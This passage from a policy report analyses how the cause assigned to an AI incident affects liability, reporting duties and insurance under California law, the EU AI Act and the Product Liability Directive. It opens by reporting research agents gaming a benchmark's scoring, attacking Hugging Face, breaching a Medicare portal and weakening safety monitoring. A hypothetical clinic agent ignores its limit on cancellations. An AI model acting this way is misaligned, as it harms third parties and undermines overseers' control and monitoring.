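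OpenAI also blamed its own operations. It had not run its existing monitors on these tests, although they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI cited both misalignment and operational failure in its first full analysis, which it published five weeks after disclosing the incident. Anthropic had not cited both in its first diagnosis in July, which it published a week after it started looking.

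METR and Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. The investigators and OpenAI broadly agree about the motive. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, so Hugging Face would have struggled to explain the motive from its own records.

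Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the research model, kept its largest planned training run on hold and required that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken, which Anthropic regrets not doing with Mythos 5.

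According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. In 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal and that agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring in two cases. It said the two monitoring cases could be "benign" over-persistence.

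## Laws and insurance terms that depend on the assigned cause

Some laws and insurance policies make a report, a defence or a payment depend on the cause of an incident, so a company can gain or lose money by its choice of cause label. No one has to report or pay anything because of a label in a public incident database. The main rules were at different stages on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | What it governs | Status |
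|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | Defences in lawsuits over harm from AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Incident reports by developers of the largest models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 243 (California) | Safeguards on companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026, with yearly reports from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incident reports by developers of the most capable models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
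| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Incident reports by companies that sell them | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for defective products, including software | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Congress does not seem to have passed a law displacing any of the three California laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress could quickly change its effect.

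### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rules out a defence similar to the one the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban "narrow but targeted". The plaintiff must still prove carelessness or a defect, and defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". AB 316 does not bar OpenAI's main argument in *Raine*, that the user misused the product, because that argument does not depend on autonomy.

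Foreseeability will probably cause the most trouble. A company is not allowed to tell the jury that its agent acted on its own, but it can say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Much of the same evidence supports both arguments. The claim that nobody could have predicted the behaviour gets weaker as developers publish their models' faults. Cursor's agent in the PocketOS case ran on a model with a documented tendency to overstep, and a company in that position would struggle to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

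A defendant might also try to name the AI itself as the other "entity" and assign most of the fault to it. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would bring back the defence that the statute abolishes.

### SB 53 and incidents defined by the model's conduct

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

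- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The statute reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
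- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category requires no actual harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The deception category also depends most on the developer's diagnosis. Suppose an agent switches off a monitor that is slowing down its work. If the developer concludes that the agent was merely persistent, as OpenAI thought possible in its two monitoring cases, there may be no deception to report. If the developer does find deception, it would still have to judge the effect on catastrophic risk to decide whether the incident must be reported.

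Based on Anthropic's account, its models' break-ins during security tests probably fell outside all four SB 53 categories. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the company found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic changed its diagnosis from operational failure to misalignment, but that change would therefore not have required it to report the break-ins under the law.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. They have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The reporting form must have a field for why the incident qualifies, but the law does not require one for the cause. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so outsiders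 cannot easily check a developer's reasoning. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly summary with the names removed.

### SB 243 and missing safeguards

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user of this at least every three hours. Some of these duties resemble the safeguards that Garcia said Character.AI lacked.

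A person injured by a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The text has no rule for counting violations. If an operator left out 40 reminders, a minor might claim $40,000, or only $1,000 if a court treated the whole failure as one violation. The plaintiff has to connect the injury to the missing safeguard but does not have to show why the model wrote what it did. The user's conduct still matters in one respect, because an operator may not "know" that a user is a minor if the child lied about their age.

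The statute excludes bots used only for customer service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could still leave disputes, for instance over whether repeated contact with a customer counts as a sustained relationship.

### The EU AI Act's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has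 it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

The provider must report at the latest 15 days after it learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for critical infrastructure or for a breach that affects people across several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule would help investigators who want to re-run the original version. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

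The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Some online copies of Article 73 still give 2 August 2026, which remains the general starting date under the Act's amended *Article 113* but is not the date for the high-risk rules.

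Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, concludes in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the duty to report also starts on the later dates. That seems right in practice, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems can't bind anyone until the law classifies some systems as high-risk. Even then, a type of system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly.

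The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how a provider should judge the cause of an incident. It uses the but-for test and includes indirect harm, as when a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses an illness. But it excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users", an exception that Article 73 does not contain. If the final guidance keeps this exception, a provider that attributes an incident to user error may not have to report it.

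The exception may turn out to be small, because the draft still includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and many user errors are easy to foresee. The draft also cites the EU's law on medical devices, which counts a user's error as an incident if the product's ergonomic features led to it. That would be a better rule for AI agents, whose mistakes often begin with an unclear request. No final version of the guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

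Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, so the delay for high-risk systems does not affect it (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

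Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in November. The Act's definition of harm may leave a gap, because an agent that enters a company's database and copies a few files may cause none of the four outcomes in the definition, however badly misaligned the agent is.

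### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving carelessness. It expressly treats software as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces had left uncertain. Software placed on the market before the December 2026 cut-off stays under the old rules. But if a later update substantially modifies it, the directive's preamble treats the modified version as newly placed on the market.

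The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

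These rules make the exact technical cause less important. Aesthetify argued that nobody could establish why its chatbot had erred. In an injury case under the directive, that argument could help the claimant, because it is a reason to relax the burden of proof.

Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the injured person, though the manufacturer may then try to recover some of the money from the third party. Only a mistake by the injured person, or by someone for whom they are responsible, can reduce their compensation. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Companies cannot claim under it, so a business like PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted bookings.

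### What insurance policies exclude

Insurers have mostly excluded AI as a technology, whatever caused the loss. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, prepared optional exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase as requiring only a loose causal link, so the exclusion could apply whether the error was in the user's request or the model's response. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a still wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It applies to claims based on practically any use, deployment or development of AI, by anyone.

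A policyholder may still benefit from identifying a separate human cause. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man who had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol drove off the road while hunting, and the pistol went off and injured his passenger. His home insurance excluded car accidents, but California's Supreme Court held that the insurer had to pay because his careless work on the pistol was a cause independent of his driving. A mistaken instruction to an AI agent is harder to treat as an independent cause, since it usually harms nobody until the agent acts on it.

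If a policy has no AI exclusion, coverage depends more on intent. Standard American liability policies exclude injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Misuse in the broad sense includes both a scammer who deliberately uses a chatbot to hurt people and an employee who carelessly breaks the vendor's terms, but only the scammer would lose cover under this exclusion. A diagnosis of misalignment should not trigger it, because the agent's aims are not the policyholder's. The exclusion could apply, however, if managers knew the agent was harming people and left it running.

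Specialist AI insurance can give a business a reason to blame the AI system rather than its staff. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To collect on such a policy, a business has to show that the system failed, and blaming its own staff would undermine the claim.

### Cancelled appointments under two labels

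Suppose a clinic buys a support agent from a software vendor, which built it on an AI lab's frontier model. A doctor falls ill, and a receptionist types "clear Dr Weber's list" without giving a date. The agent cancels three months of appointments, although its instructions require it to ask before cancelling more than 20. Staff restore most of the appointments within two days, but one patient misses a follow-up, nobody notices her infection, and she spends a week in hospital.

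The vendor calls this user error because the receptionist gave no date, but the clinic calls it model misbehaviour because the agent ignored its limit. The table shows how the Californian rules would apply if the clinic were in California and how the EU rules would apply if the clinic were in Germany. In both cases, the agent is assumed to have gone on sale after 9 December 2026.

| Rule | If the label is user error | If the label is model misbehaviour |
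|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | The vendor can shift fault to the clinic | The vendor cannot blame the agent's autonomy, but can argue that its conduct was unforeseeable |
| SB 53 | No report | The lab may have to report a loss of control |
| SB 243 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| AI Act, for a scheduling agent | No report | No report |
| AI Act, if the agent also triaged emergency patients and the rules had started | The draft guidance might excuse the vendor | The vendor reports within 15 days |
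| Product Liability Directive | The vendor owes full compensation if the agent was defective | The same, but the defect is easier to prove |
| General liability policy with a generative-AI exclusion | The clinic has a weak argument for cover | Probably no cover |
| Policy on AI performance | Probably no payment | Payment if the agent fell below the agreed standard |

The result under SB 53 is uncertain because the statute does not define "loss of control". An agent that ignores a numerical limit has escaped control in an ordinary sense, and a patient was harmed. The lab could argue that lawmakers meant something much more serious. The lab is also the first to decide whether its own model's conduct qualifies.

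How the AI Act applies depends on what the vendor sells the agent for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health care, but not ordinary scheduling. If the agent were high-risk, the week in hospital would count as serious harm under the draft guidance. The lost appointments would not count as irreversible disruption, because staff could rebuild the list.

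Suppose a California jury values the patient's loss at $300,000 and finds that she did nothing wrong. If it mainly blames the receptionist, it might assign 75% of the fault to the clinic, which is legally responsible for its employees, and 25% to the vendor. The clinic would then bear $225,000 and the vendor $75,000. If it mainly blames the agent, it might reverse those shares. Either way, the patient receives $300,000 if both companies can pay.

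In Germany, she could claim her whole loss from the vendor under the directive even if the receptionist was also at fault. She would still need to show a defect, and the vendor could use the label "user error" to help deny one. She would reply that people are entitled to expect an agent to ask which day they mean before it cancels three months of appointments. Patients who lost only time would get nothing under the directive, whatever the correct cause.

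### Which label a company would prefer

The vendor has good reasons to prefer the label "user error", which lowers its share of the damages in California and might excuse it from reporting the incident in the EU. AB 316 slightly strengthens this preference because it rules out one way of blaming the model but no way of blaming a person.

The clinic has conflicting interests in how the cause is assigned. In a dispute with the vendor, it wants to show that the agent misbehaved. In a dispute with an insurer that excludes generative AI, it would do better to stress the receptionist's mistake. If it also holds a performance policy, a claim on that policy requires the agent to have failed. A lawyer in one dispute may obtain what the clinic wrote in another and could use it against the clinic.

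It's hard to tell how much these incentives influence what companies say. Amazon attributed the Kiro disruption to user error, although none of these rules seems to have required it to report anything. Protecting the reputation of a product it sells would explain that choice equally well. Anthropic adopted a less flattering diagnosis of its models' break-ins without any apparent legal reward. Reporting rules can reduce the pressure a little. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. An injured person can still seek the same facts in a lawsuit.

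One counter-argument is that companies gain little from choosing a convenient cause when rules are based on harm. If a company must report whenever its system contributes to a patient's hospital stay, it cannot avoid the report by blaming the receptionist. The Product Liability Directive and Article 73 come closest to this approach. Under the directive, a third party's error does not reduce the patient's compensation. Article 73 requires a report even if a causal link is only reasonably likely, though the draft guidance's exception for user error would weaken this requirement.

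Harm-based rules still require a judgement about what caused the harm. A log can show why a clinic's appointment disappeared, but not whether a chatbot made a teenager's depression worse. These rules also don't require reports of warning signs, such as a model deceiving its developer and being caught by an engineer before anyone is hurt. California's deception category covers that case, but it relies on the developer's judgement of what the model was doing.

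For compensation, the harm-based approach seems better, because the patient's losses are the same whoever made the mistake. For early warnings, a law could require developers to report specific conduct that appears in a log, such as an agent disabling a monitor or exceeding a set limit on its permissions, whatever explanation the developer prefers. Regulators would receive many more reports of harmless faults, but a developer could report an incident without first deciding whether its model had been deceptive.
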